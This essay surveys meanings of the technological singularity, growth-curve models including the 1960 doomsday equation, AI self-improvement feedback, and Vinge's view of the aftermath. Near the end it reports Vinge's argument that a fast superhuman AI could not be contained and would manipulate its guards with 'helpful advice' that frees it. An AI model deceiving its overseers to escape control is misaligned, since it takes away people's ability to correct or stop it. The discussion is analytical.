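# The Technological Singularity as a Trend or an End-State, and What Follows When Futurist Goals Are Reached

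## What people mean by a technological singularity

A technological singularity is a proposed transition after which human affairs no longer run as they did before. People who expect one usually attribute it to either accelerating technological progress or the arrival of minds more intelligent than human ones. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers had the idea first. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers took it up later, and they still argue about how likely it is and how soon it might come.

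A less discussed disagreement underlies those arguments, about what kind of thing the word refers to. Some writers use "singularity" for a process in which progress keeps speeding up, with no implied finish. Others use it for a condition that the world reaches and then stays in, for example one where superintelligent machines exist, or where technology has advanced about as far as physics allows. Asking what comes after the singularity makes sense if it is a condition, but is odd if it is a process that never stops. The first step is therefore to settle whether that question has an answer. If it does, the next question is what becomes of the people who have organised careers, movements and plans around reaching the singularity, once they have what they wanted.

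### How the word picked up its meanings

The word first appears in *John von Neumann*, a memorial by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) to his late friend. Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes it was making to human life. Progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". The passage gives no date or definition and does not mention thinking machines. Ulam does not say which of the two men chose the word, though later writers credit von Neumann. In the less famous sentence just before it, von Neumann worries that people may one day stop caring about science and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind". The remark already joins a trend (progress that keeps accelerating) to an ending (affairs that cannot continue),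 but it does not explain how the two are connected.

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, supplied a mechanism. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded, in his best-known line, that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make", provided the machine is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Writers who quote him often omit that condition. He thought people would no longer need to invent, but machines would continue inventing. Good never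 used the word "singularity", as Nikola Danaylov (2012) points out in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician, computer scientist and novelist, tied the word "singularity" to the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry quotes his January 1983 column in *Omni*, where he compared that arrival to the centre of a black hole, which nobody can see into. Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also disagreed with von Neumann, who he thought had still been thinking of "normal progress". Without superhuman minds, Vinge wrote, the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed.

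The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass readership and moved the emphasis back to acceleration. *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), describes the singularity as a "future period" in which technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. He insists that the growth rates stay finite, and that the curve looks vertical only to people who have not enhanced their own minds. Yet in the last of the six epochs, intelligence spreads through all the matter in the universe. Kurzweil calls this an "ultimate destiny", which suggests an end-state as well as a trend.

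### Three schools

By 2007 the word covered so many ideas that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), complained that they were being blended into "Singularity paste" and tried to separate them. He identified three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

He calls one school Accelerating Change and names Kurzweil among its advocates. Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself and so speeds up, while people intuitively expect change to be linear, with the coming decades bringing about as much of it as past ones did. Change is faster now than it was 500 years ago, and it was faster then than 5,000 years ago. The strong claim is that this acceleration also follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when particular technologies,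 including AI, will arrive.

Vinge represents the Event Horizon school. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, and that technology will soon improve on those brains. This would make the future different in kind from the present, which better gadgets could not do. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about a world run by smarter-than-human minds. Similarly, to know where Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would move next, a person would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue.

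The Intelligence Explosion school goes back to Good, and Yudkowsky lists himself in it. Its core claim, from Good, is that intelligence makes technology, so technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. According to the strong claim, this loop runs away once each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, just as a nuclear chain reaction grows when each splitting atom splits more than one other. Progress then moves at the speed of transistors instead of human neurons, and it produces superintelligence before it runs into physical limits.

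Yudkowsky argues that the three core claims support one another. He doesn't explain how, but the links can be inferred. If technological progress accelerates itself, smarter-than-human minds seem closer than intuition suggests. If such minds arrive, the future will be fundamentally different. And if intelligence produces technology, their arrival will speed up progress again.

The strong claims, however, contradict one another. Suppose someone extends today's rate of improvement in computer chips past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make a prediction for 2099. If the strong Event Horizon claim is true, the prediction is worthless, because it amounts to outguessing a superior mind. If the strong Intelligence Explosion claim is true, the prediction is wrong, because progress will no longer follow the old trend once machines drive it. Yudkowsky stops there, but the strong Event Horizon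 and Intelligence Explosion claims also contradict each other, because a confident forecast of a rapid climb to superintelligence is a forecast about a world that is supposed to be absolutely unpredictable.

His sorting is useful, but its categories are neater than the views of the people in them. He treats the Event Horizon as the original meaning of "singularity" because Vinge coined the word. Danaylov objects that Vinge belongs equally with the Intelligence Explosion, and Vinge's 1993 paper supports this, since it quotes Good at length and builds on his ideas. In one place Vinge calls superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity", which makes the essence something that exists, but a few pages later he says it is the "intellectual runaway", which is something that happens.

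### Nine meanings

A longer inventory comes from Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, a 2010 paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He collected nine meanings from the literature and found that many writers, Vinge among them, mix several. Sandberg lists the nine without grouping them by type. Sorted by whether each picks out a process, a moment or a lasting condition, they look like this:

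| What it picks out | Meaning | In brief | Proponents Sandberg lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Kurzweil; the futurist John Smart |
| Process | Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the making of better technology | The computer scientist Gary Flake |
| Process | Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Good, Yudkowsky |
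| Moment | Prediction horizon | Past this point, present knowledge is no guide to the future | Vinge |
| Moment | Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection pays off but destabilises, until a crisis changes the dynamics | The physicists Didier Sornette and Geoffrey West |
| Moment | Inflexion point | Growth stops speeding up and begins to slow | The Extropian FAQ, a transhumanist document; the physicist Theodore Modis |
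| Moment | Infinite progress | The rate of progress reaches infinity at a finite date | Few, if any |
| Way into a lasting condition | Emergence of superintelligence | Minds smarter than human ones come into existence | The Singularity Institute |
| Way into a lasting condition | Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation, perhaps with posthumans succeeding humans | The theologian Pierre Teilhard de Chardin; the cyberneticists Valentin Turchin and Francis Heylighen |

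None of the nine definitions explicitly names a lasting condition. The two that come closest name the transition into one. A writer can therefore use the word "singularity" correctly without ever describing what things are like afterward.

Some of these classifications are debatable. The inflexion point is a moment, but anyone who believes in it also believes that growth levels off afterwards. Sandberg reasons that if the universe holds only a finite number of useful facts, knowledge must eventually approach a ceiling, and the singularity would be the historically brief passage from a pre-technological state to a maximally advanced one. Yudkowsky was dismissive of this meaning, asking what made the date of fastest change interesting apart from its definition, and what followed from it. Sandberg's version at least partly answers him, since it predicts a plateau.

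Sandberg also remarks that writers are confused about whether the feature that matters is the point-like event, its uniqueness in history, the nature of the overall process or the big historical trend. As a result, two people could agree about every machine that engineers will build between now and 2100 and still disagree about whether a singularity had occurred, because one used the term for an event and the other for a trend.

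The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three senses of the word. In a loose sense, it refers to ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In a very strict sense, it refers to speed and intelligence going to infinity, which he grants the laws of physics don't allow. He adopts a moderate sense, Good's intelligence explosion, with or without infinities. That is a sensible choice for examining an argument about superintelligence, but it doesn't settle whether the explosion leads to any particular outcome.

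### The trend reading and the end-state reading

The nine meanings reduce to two main readings for the question of what comes next. In the trend reading, the singularity is a continuing process of acceleration that implies no final condition. In the end-state reading, it is, or leads to, a condition that the world reaches and then stays in.

Asking what comes next means something different for a trend than for an end-state. If the tide in a harbour is rising, the next thing is more water, and an hour later the question gets the same kind of answer. If the harbour is full, the deep boats can leave, and the crews who were waiting for enough water have to find something else to do. Both descriptions may be true of the same water on the same day, but only the full harbour is an end-state that something can come after.

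Calling the singularity a trend leaves open whether it ends, so a person can hold this view without believing that acceleration will go on forever. Whether it could depends partly on the mathematics of growth, since some growth curves have a ceiling or a final date and others have neither.

Yudkowsky's core claims fit either the trend or the end-state reading, but the strong claims require a choice. Smooth curves that forecasters can extend decade after decade fit the trend reading. A surge that ends in superintelligence close to physical limits fits the end-state reading, as does Chalmers's more moderate claim that an explosion might push speed and intelligence to the limits of what is physically possible. Under the strong Event Horizon claim, there may be an "after", but no one can describe it. Kurzweil needs the trend reading for his curves and the end-state reading for the destiny he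 predicts.

A third option is that a singularity is a transition between two trends. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, the economist Robin Hanson divides economic history into eras, each with its own roughly steady growth rate. While people lived by hunting and gathering, the human population doubled about every quarter of a million years. Farming populations doubled about every 900 years. The industrial economy doubles about every 15 years. Each switch between eras took much less time than the old economy had needed to double once, and Hanson calls these switches singularities.

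Hanson disagrees with Kurzweil about the facts as well as the wording. He sees little sign of accelerating growth in world economic data from 1950 to 2003, and argues that growth instead jumps on rare occasions and then holds steady. He admits that his figures are less reliable the further back they go, and two well-documented jumps are weak evidence that another will come. If another jump followed the same pattern, perhaps because machines could do most human mental work, the economy would grow 60 to 250 times faster. Hanson estimates that it would then double in between a week and a month, but dividing a 15-year doubling time by his own factors gives roughly three weeks to three months.

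Under this third option, what comes next is a new, faster steady rate, though another switch may follow. This also makes singularities much less exotic, because if the Industrial Revolution was one, as Hanson says, people have been living after a singularity for generations.

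## Which growth curves have an end and which do not

Three kinds of growth curve can look almost identical for decades and then diverge widely. Suppose a quantity, such as an economy's output, starts at 1 and grows by about 2% in its first year.

On an exponential curve the growth rate stays at 2% a year, so the quantity doubles every 35 years. On a hyperbolic curve the rate rises with the quantity. In this example it is 2% times the square root of the quantity, so it reaches 4% a year when the quantity is 4 and 20% when the quantity is 100. On a logistic curve the rate falls as the quantity nears a ceiling, which is 100 here.

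| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.23 | 1.22 |
| 50 | 2.7 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 90 | 6.0 | 100 | 5.8 |
| 99 | 7.2 | 10,000 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 7.4 | infinite | 6.9 |
| 230 | 99 | no meaningful value | 50 |

By year 50 the hyperbolic curve has risen clearly above the other two, and its growth rate has doubled. The exponential and logistic curves are much harder to tell apart. Even in year 90 they differ by only 5%, and with a ceiling of 1,000 instead of 100 they would differ by only half a percent. Historical statistics are rarely accurate enough to show such a small difference, so a society could grow for most of a century without finding out whether its growth had a ceiling.

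The curves also differ in what comes next. Exponential growth continues at the same rate. Logistic growth levels off near a value of 100, which is a clear end-state. The hyperbolic formula reaches infinity in year 100. No real economy can do that, so the formula must stop applying by then, and it can't be used to predict what follows.

### The exponent that decides

Sandberg discusses an equation, x′ = g·x^φ, that covers both exponential and hyperbolic growth. Here x is the quantity, x′ is its growth per year, g sets the initial pace, and the exponent φ (phi) measures how strongly size feeds back into growth.

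If φ is 1, growth is proportional to size, and the curve is exponential. If φ is above 1, the doubling time shrinks so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. When x starts at 1, the formula reaches infinity after 1/(g(φ − 1)) years. The hyperbolic example has g = 0.02 and φ = 1.5, which gives 100 years. With the same g, an exponent of 1.1 would give 500 years, and 1.01 would give 5,000. If φ is below 1, the quantity still grows without limit, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. With φ = 0.5 and the same g, it would reach 3.6 by year 90.

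No value of φ produces a ceiling. The equation needs another term to have one, as in the logistic version, x′ = r·x·(K − x), where r is a constant and growth approaches zero as x approaches the ceiling K.

Growth in this family is exponential only when φ is exactly 1. Sandberg describes a paper by growth theorists who accept only that value for the growth of knowledge. They reject higher values because knowledge would become infinite, which is impossible, and lower values because knowledge would have started from nothing at a definite date in the past. Sandberg objects that a model doesn't have to hold for all time. Newton's theory of gravity also produces infinities where it stops applying, and people still use it everywhere else. His objection seems right, since an equation can describe three centuries of growth well and still be useless for the year after.

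Growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. Sandberg gives two examples when summarising work by the roboticist Hans Moravec. If x′ = (1 + log x)·x, growth is double exponential, meaning that the exponent grows exponentially, but x is finite at every date. If the logarithm is squared, x reaches infinity at a finite date. Evidence that growth is speeding up is therefore not enough to show that it has a final date.

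### Why an exponential curve has no special moment

An exponential curve looks the same from every point on it. Moving 35 years along the curve in the example doubles every figure, and relabelling the axis undoes the doubling. The physicist Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, describes this as a symmetry in time that keeps any one moment from being unique. Exponential growth is also very common. The computer scientist Ed Felten, in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, gives the example of a bank account that earns 1% a year. Computing power has grown faster, doubling about every 18 months for roughly fifty years, but the curve has the same shape.

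The writer Kevin Kelly turned this into an objection in 2006 in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, on his blog, The Technium. Exponential growth plotted on an ordinary chart shoots upwards at the right-hand edge, wherever that edge is. Kelly includes drawings by Philip Winston in which the curve looks vertical 30 years from now. When Winston extends the same curve by another decade, that part looks almost flat and a later part looks vertical. In a preface added when he reposted the essay, Kelly calls the singularity "an ongoing illusion" that will always seem about to happen. Tim Tyler made much the same case earlier in *The Singularity is Nonsense*, and credits Lyle Burkhead with making it before him.

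Kelly's main example is "Countdown to Singularity", a chart by Kurzweil. It plots how long ago each milestone happened, from the origin of life to the personal computer, against the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the value by ten, and the points fall close to a straight line. The chart stops about 30 years before the present. Kevin Drum, a writer for the *Washington Monthly*, extended the line to the present and found that the singularity should be happening now. Kelly adds that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and concluded that it was happening then.

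Kelly calls the trend on this chart exponential, but a straight line on those axes means the trend is hyperbolic, with the waits between events shrinking to zero at a particular date. Very roughly, each wait on the chart is half of the time that remained until the present. The waits run out at the present only because the axis counts years before the present. Franklin's chart would also have needed a different list of events. If he had used only Kurzweil's pre-1800 milestones, his line would have flattened towards the end. To keep it straight, he would have had to add recent events that later writers left out. He quite likely would have done so, since, as Sandberg warns, recent events are better documented and seem more dramatic. So Kelly is probably right that the chart can't date anything, but that is as much because of how people choose milestones as because of the mathematics.

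One of Kurzweil's best-known figures has a similar weakness. In *The Six Epochs* he predicts that the twenty-first century will see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate, because the rate doubles every decade. If the rate doubles smoothly, the total for the century is (10/ln 2) × (2^10 − 1), or about 14,800 years. Counting each decade at its final rate gives 20,460, which may be how he got his figure.

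Either way, the calculation does not depend on the year 2000. On the same assumption, someone in 1900 could have predicted 20,000 years of progress by 2000, measured at the 1900 rate, and someone in 1700 could have predicted the same amount by 1800, measured at the 1700 rate. The assumption also cannot have held for very long, because it implies that progress in the year 1000 was about 10^30 times slower than in 2000.

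Kurzweil replies to this kind of objection that growth stays finite and only unenhanced observers would see a break. He imagines 1,000 scientists, each 1,000 times more intelligent than today's and working 1,000 times faster. For them, one calendar year would be like a millennium.

This answer is better than Kelly's essay allows for, because human ability is a fixed standard that doesn't depend on the date. If Franklin had compared machines with brains in 1800, he would not have concluded that machines were about to overtake people. But the date is then special only because the curve passes the level of the human brain. The curve itself doesn't change there, and enhanced observers would see no break in it.

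The reply also needs more than steady exponential growth. Kevin Kenny, commenting on Felten's post, notes that people mostly perceive proportional change, and 2% growth is proportionally the same at every level, so the world would feel faster only if the percentage rate rose. Kurzweil says that it does rise for information technology. Growth in his model is double exponential, so it always remains finite. Sandberg points out that this is only because computing resources in the model grow on a fixed schedule, regardless of how much people know. If extra knowledge made those resources grow any faster, the model would reach infinity at a finite date.

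### Infinite population by November 2026

Felten writes that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, disputes this in the comments. Human population growth rose from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%, and most measures of human output have sped up similarly.

The most famous attempt to put a date on this acceleration appeared in *Science* in 1960. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot suggested that people differ from fruit flies in a bottle, which compete for limited food. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at surviving and may grow faster. As Shendruk (2026) recounts in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, they fitted a curve to 24 historical estimates of world population. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity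 in the Anthropocene* (2025) restates the constants they found:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that the population doubles in about half of whatever time remains. The formula reaches infinity at 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who calls the exact day a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday. The fit had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, which extends to the spring of 2032, so the passing of that day does not refute the formula.

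Population figures refute the formula, which gives about 96 billion people for the start of 2025. The actual figure for 2025 was 8.23 billion, according to StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026), which uses United Nations estimates.

Still, Kelly's objection doesn't apply to a hyperbola like this one. An exponential trend looks about to explode whenever anyone draws it, but a hyperbola points to one date, which gets closer as time passes. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that, with their equation and the evidence available at the time, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110, and Napoleon to within 30. Such a forecast is more useful than one that always puts the event in the near future, because it becomes more precise with time and can turn out to be wrong.

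Writers disagree about when the trend broke. Sandberg says population has not fitted the curve since 1970, *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* puts the visible divergence in the late 1970s, Shendruk says the formula worked until the 1990s, and Yakovenko dates the departure to after 2000. Most of the disagreement disappears once we separate growth rates from population totals.

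The world population growth rate peaked at just over 2% in 1963, as Ortiz-Ospina (2026) reports in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*. The formula required only about 1.6% that year, but 2% by 1977 and 4% by 2002, so the real rate fell below the required one in the 1970s. The population itself took longer to fall below the formula's figure because it had been above it. It was 5 billion in 1987, when the formula gave 4.7 billion, and 6 billion in 1999, when the formula gave 6.8 billion.

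The trend broke partly because people can't reproduce arbitrarily fast. Yakovenko suggests that it had to fail once the time it allowed for substantial growth shrank to about a human lifetime. But population growth slowed long before it reached any biological maximum, because people chose to have fewer children. Sandberg cites Francis Heylighen's view that parents switched to investing more in each child. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the same hyperbola from the assumption that the feedback from population to growth is small, but this assumption fails as the formula approaches its date.

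Yakovenko has refitted the curve with data up to 2023. He plots 1 divided by the population, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line that falls to zero and makes any departure easy to see. Between 10,000 and 3000 BCE the population grew roughly exponentially, tripling about every three thousand years. Growth then became faster than exponential. From 1700 to 2000 the data follow a hyperbola that would reach infinity in 2030, but after 2000 they depart from it.

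He expects population to peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 and fall to 5.8 billion by about 2062. Although his World Bank figures run slightly below the UN's, this forecast already looks wrong, because the UN-based estimate for July 2026 is 8.30 billion, with growth still at 0.83% a year. The United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) say only that the peak will probably come within this century, and StatisticsTimes projects that the population will be shrinking by 2084. The physicist Sergei Kapitza had earlier proposed that population would level off instead of falling. The hyperbola can't show which of them is right, because curves that match past growth equally well can end very differently.

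Von Foerster may not have expected doomsday. Rocha (2026) argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that the original paper was tongue-in-cheek. Its last pages propose that society could control its population much as a thermostat controls temperature.

### What a date of infinity might mean

A model by the economist Michael Kremer explains why population might have followed a hyperbola. As Johansen and Sornette (2001) describe it in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, the model makes three assumptions. Output per person stays at subsistence level, so any gain in output leads to more people rather than richer ones. Output depends on technology and the number of workers. Technology improves at a rate proportional to the population, because more people means more inventors, each building on what is already known. Together, these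 assumptions give L′ = c·L², where L is the population and c is a constant. This is the general rule with φ = 2, so L reaches infinity at a finite date.

Kremer tested the model against population estimates going back a million years and found that the population growth rate had risen roughly in line with population size. The model also fits the evidence that, while Eurasia and Africa, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania were cut off from one another, technology advanced faster in the regions with more people. Its weak point in modern times is the assumption about subsistence. When richer people stop having more children, better technology no longer produces more inventors, which breaks the feedback loop, although technology itself can keep improving.

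The physicists Johansen and Sornette fitted curves of this type to world population, world output and six stock market indices. A simple fit to population gave a date of 2078. They then allowed for oscillations that speed up as the date approaches, repeated the fit with various data points left out, and got 2052, plus or minus ten years. They think an infinity in a model foreshadows "an important transition or change of regime", and don't expect anything to become infinite.

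Their analogy is a coin spinning on a table, which wobbles faster and faster until friction stops it. The wobble reaches an infinite rate only in the idealised equations, but a real coin still ends up lying flat. On this view, the slowdown in population growth, which they date from 1970, corresponds to the friction. It began about 80 years before the predicted date, a gap equal to only 4% of the two thousand years they studied.

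This is a sensible way to read an infinity, but it makes the theory hard to test. Continued acceleration would have supported it, and they count the slowdown as support too. A transition spread over 80 years or more would also be compatible with almost anything that happens in a person's lifetime. Yakovenko objects more specifically that the data since 2000 don't fit a date as late as 2040 or 2050.

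A hyperbola is a reason to expect that an era will end, but the date of its singularity doesn't indicate what the next regime will be. Johansen and Sornette's guesses include a severe recession, a balance with nature in which knowledge replaces the pursuit of wealth, and the colonisation of other planets. Colonisation would restart the acceleration and lead to another singularity, probably centuries later.

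### The middle of an S-curve

A logistic curve also has a special date, the midpoint, when it adds the most per year. In the worked example this is year 230, when the quantity reaches 50 and is growing by 0.5 a year. The Extropian FAQ and Modis call this inflexion point the singularity. Whether it would feel like a peak of change depends on whether people notice the amount added each year or the percentage growth, which in the example has been falling since the start and is down to 1% by the midpoint.

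Modis collected turning points in the history of life and technology and estimated how much complexity each one had added. According to Sandberg, he found that a single large S-curve fitted them best, with the present about halfway through the history of the universe. Kurzweil replotted the same data and concluded that the rate of change was doubling every decade. Modis then published a critique that questioned Kurzweil's methods and whether the data were independent. Such disagreements arise easily because data from before the midpoint of an S-curve often fit an exponential nearly as well, and lists of turning points are far rougher than the numbers in the worked example.

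In another study that Sandberg describes, D. J. LePoire charted the progress of subfields of physics, such as optics and quantum mechanics, and found that each roughly followed an S-curve. He put the midpoint of physics as a whole around 1925. If he is right, physics passed its singularity, in the sense of a midpoint, about a century ago, and physicists still have plenty to do.

A plateau in one technology doesn't imply a plateau in technology generally. Meyer and Vallee found that growth in areas such as power and speed was probably hyperbolic overall, but consisted of many smaller S-curves, with a new technology taking over as the old one levelled off. Fitting curves to past growth can't show whether the whole series has a ceiling, because that depends on physics.

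### Steps between exponentials

Hanson's rival explanation of the same acceleration is that history consists of steady growth rates separated by rare jumps. Sandberg reports an earlier version of Hanson's analysis, with doubling times of 224,000 years for hunting, 909 years for farming and 6.3 years for industry. Hanson's later article gives 15 years for industry, but its forecast of a week to a month doesn't match his growth factors. The earlier figure probably explains the mismatch, because dividing 6.3 years by those factors gives 9 to 38 days, which is close to his forecast.

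Hanson and the researchers who fit hyperbolas disagree about the shape of nearly the same data. Hanson found that a hyperbola fitted world output worse than a few exponentials did. Yet Johansen and Sornette report that when Hanson plotted world output against the time left until 2050, he got a reasonably straight line, with wiggles at the transitions. Theplot can be read as a hyperbola with some noise or as a series of exponentials that together resemble a hyperbola.

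Hyperbolic growth has to break down near the date at which its curve goes to infinity, but a staircase has no such date, so its current step could last a long time.

A model of city growth that Sandberg summarises combines the two. In large cities, wealth and innovation rise more than proportionally with population, so growth heads towards infinity at a finite date. Before then, the city runs short of resources and starts to collapse unless a major innovation begins a new cycle of growth. Each cycle leaves a bigger city, which reaches its next crisis sooner. Such a society never settles into a final state, because it needs major innovations at shorter and shorter intervals. Growth in the model still becomes infinite unless the innovations stop first.

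### Whether AI research feeds back strongly enough

Kremer's loop between population and technology broke when people chose to have fewer children. AI could restore the loop, since developers can copy a machine researcher as soon as they can afford the hardware to run it. In the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model, machines join the community of computer scientists, and the cost of computing falls faster as the community grows. According to Sandberg's summary, the model reaches infinity less than five years after machines approach human ability. Spending a hundred times less on AI extends this to only about 21 years.

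Economists have also looked for signs of such a loop. In 2021 William Nordhaus published tests for an approaching economic singularity, including whether productivity growth was accelerating, and concluded that the singularity was not near. His data predate the current generation of AI, so they are now useful mainly as a baseline. Broad economic statistics would also be slow to show a feedback loop that began inside a few AI companies.

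In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) consider what would happen once AI systems did all the research needed to improve AI. The answer depends on a returns parameter, the number of times output doubles when research input doubles once. Suppose input is all the research done so far and output is the quality of AI software. Better software does more research per month, so the returns parameter takes the place of φ in the general rule. Progress accelerates if the parameter is above 1, but if it is below 1, automation speeds up progress at first and then progress slows again.

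For software, their central estimate is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. On the simple reading above, 1.2 means that each doubling of accumulated research takes 13% less time than the one before. At 0.4, each doubling takes about 50% longer than the last, and at 3.6 it takes about a sixth as long. The range therefore includes both slowing and accelerating progress, and Davidson and colleagues put the chance that software progress alone would accelerate at only about 50%.

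They think acceleration becomes more likely as AI takes over more of the supply chain. Historically, each doubling of research on computer hardware has produced roughly five doublings in computing power per dollar, though they expect a lower figure for the purely intellectual part of the work. They put the odds of acceleration at about 75% if AI improves both software and chip design, and about 90% if robots also build the chip factories. Twice as many robots can build twice as many new robots, which is already a return of 1, and any improvement in their design raises that return.

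Johansen and Sornette's equations show why combining feedback loops helps produce a singularity. In one of their models, the growth of knowledge depends on existing knowledge with an exponent θ and on capital with an exponent β. Growth reaches infinity at a finite date if θ + β exceeds 1, even if neither exponent does, as when θ is 0.7 and β is 0.5.

But the wider loops are also slower. Davidson and colleagues note that training a new model takes about three months, while building a chip factory takes years. Their odds also leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles. Kelly's essay raises a more basic doubt about the whole loop, since a mind might be clever enough to build its equal but not its superior.

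AI progress could also become very fast without continuing to accelerate. If machines replaced human researchers and made progress ten times faster, and it then held that pace, Davidson and colleagues would still be willing to call it an intelligence explosion. The curve would look like one of Hanson's steps. If the returns parameter did exceed 1, it probably wouldn't stay above 1, because improvements get harder to find as a technology approaches its physical limits. Growth would then be hyperbolic at first and later level off, forming an S-curve.

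## Vinge's limit on prediction and his account of what follows

Vinge's singularity is the point where forecasting fails. People predict the future from their understanding of how the world works, and he thought this understanding would fail once something more intelligent than people controlled events. The singularity in this sense is not a feature of any growth curve, though Vinge used one to guess when greater-than-human intelligence would arrive.

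### The argument step by step

The 1983 *Omni* column makes the argument in a few sentences, which Danaylov reprints, and Vinge expanded it in the 1993 essay. He never numbered his premises, but the argument seems to need all of these:

1. Technology will soon produce minds greater than human ones.
2. Those minds will then drive progress.
3. People cannot model minds greater than their own.
4. To forecast a world, people have to model whoever drives its progress.

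It follows that human forecasts stop working when such minds take over.

Vinge thought these minds could arise in four ways. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, or large networks might "wake up" together with their users. People might become so closely linked to computers that the combination counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. He was more confident that one route would succeed because there were several. But in *Technological Singularity*, a reprint of the essay with notes he added in 2003, Vinge (2013) conceded that even the biological route depends indirectly on better computer hardware, so all four could stall together.

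Vinge expected progress to speed up because of how minds solve problems. Animals adapt mainly through natural selection, which has to try out each variation in the real world. People can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines that ran such experiments faster still would bring about a change as large as the one that separated people from other animals.

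Vinge's argument depends mostly on the claim that people can't model greater minds, which he supported only with analogies. A goldfish can't understand an interview, and opera means nothing to a flatworm. He didn't defend the link between understanding minds and forecasting the world, perhaps because it seemed obvious to a novelist. The idea began as a working writer's complaint. In 1983 he wrote that realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future had become impossible, and that a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. By 1993 he was describing "an opaque wall across the future" that more and more science-fiction writers could feel.

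### What kind of limit it is

Vinge's argument is about what people can know before the transition. The question of what comes next has an answer, but they can't find it out. The argument holds whether progress afterwards speeds up for ever, levels off within a month or goes round in cycles, so it doesn't favour any of the growth curves, and his singularity is not a trend. Nor is it an end-state, since the argument leaves open whether the world afterwards ever settles down.

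In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to comment on the idea, and 13 did. In his replies, Vinge said repeatedly that he didn't mean anything would become infinite, and he agreed with the commenter Peter McCluskey that the greatest weakness of the term "singularity" was probably that it falsely suggests this.

Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, explained why he chose the term "singularity". In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regular property disappears, whether or not anything becomes infinite there. The V-shaped graph of |x|, for example, has no slope at its corner, though its height there is zero, a finite value. In physics, he added, a singularity is a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to know.

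### What he said about the aftermath

Vinge described the future at length, although he thought it was unknowable. He admitted that he had "only analogies to point to" for what would happen a month or two, or a day or two, after the event. His favourite analogy was the rise of humankind among the animals. He named the period after the event the Post-Human era, and his account of it depends on a distinction between two kinds of superhuman mind.

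Weak superhumanity is Vinge's term for a human-equivalent mind that runs faster. He argued that nobody could keep such a mind locked up. If it thought a million times faster than its guards, it would live through about 2,700 years in each of their days, and it would eventually give them some "helpful advice" that incidentally set it free. He also rejected built-in rules, because he thought that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would make it less able, and that competition would push people towards the more dangerous models.

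Strong superhumanity is a difference in kind, which Vinge found hard to describe except by comparison. A dog's mind running at enormous speed might not produce a single human insight, even after a thousand years of thinking. He thought most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak version, and that the best guesses about the world after the Singularity would come from thinking about the strong one.

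Some of those guesses are bleak. Vinge considered human extinction possible but suggested that it might not be the scariest outcome. A posthuman world would still have jobs for minds of roughly human ability, such as running individual devices or handling the lower functions of some larger mind. Some of these workers might do nothing but process signals. Others might be very human-like but so devoted to one task that people today would put them in a mental hospital. None of them need be flesh and blood, but they might be the closest thing left to humanity. The obvious precedent for how superhuman minds might treat people was how people treat animals. The only counterweight Vinge could offer was a rule he remembered Good proposing, "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors", and he admitted that most of his friends didn't believe in it.

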